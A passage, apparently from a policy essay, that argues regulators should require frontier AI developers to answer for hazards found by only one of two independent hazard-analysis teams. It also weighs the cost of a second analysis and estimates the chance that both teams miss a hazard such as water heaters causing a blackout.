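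A regulator would do better to judge how the developer responds to hazards that only one team found than to require a set overlap between the lists. A developer could meet an 80% overlap requirement by hiring two teams with the same training and blind spots. Under the first approach, the developer would have to add each hazard missing from one list to its hazard log or give a reason for rejecting it, and the outsider would report the numbers to the regulator. A large difference between the lists would then mean more work for the developer but not a failed audit.

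A second analysis of a frontier model would cost little compared with training the model. It would take much more work than the 350 hours or so that each defence contractor recorded, but those hours are only about nine weeks of one person's time. Regulators could also commission the second list. The AI Office can already run its own evaluations, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks advice from experts on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

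Even with a second list, both teams might miss the water heaters. If each team independently had a 10% chance of thinking of them, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The standard could improve those odds by requiring the second team to include people from the industries that the assistant will affect, and to write its list before seeing the developer's categories. It could also require an outsider to check each developer's dated hazard list against later incidents. That check would come too late to prevent the first blackout, but regulators would learn from it which developers' lists to trust next time.
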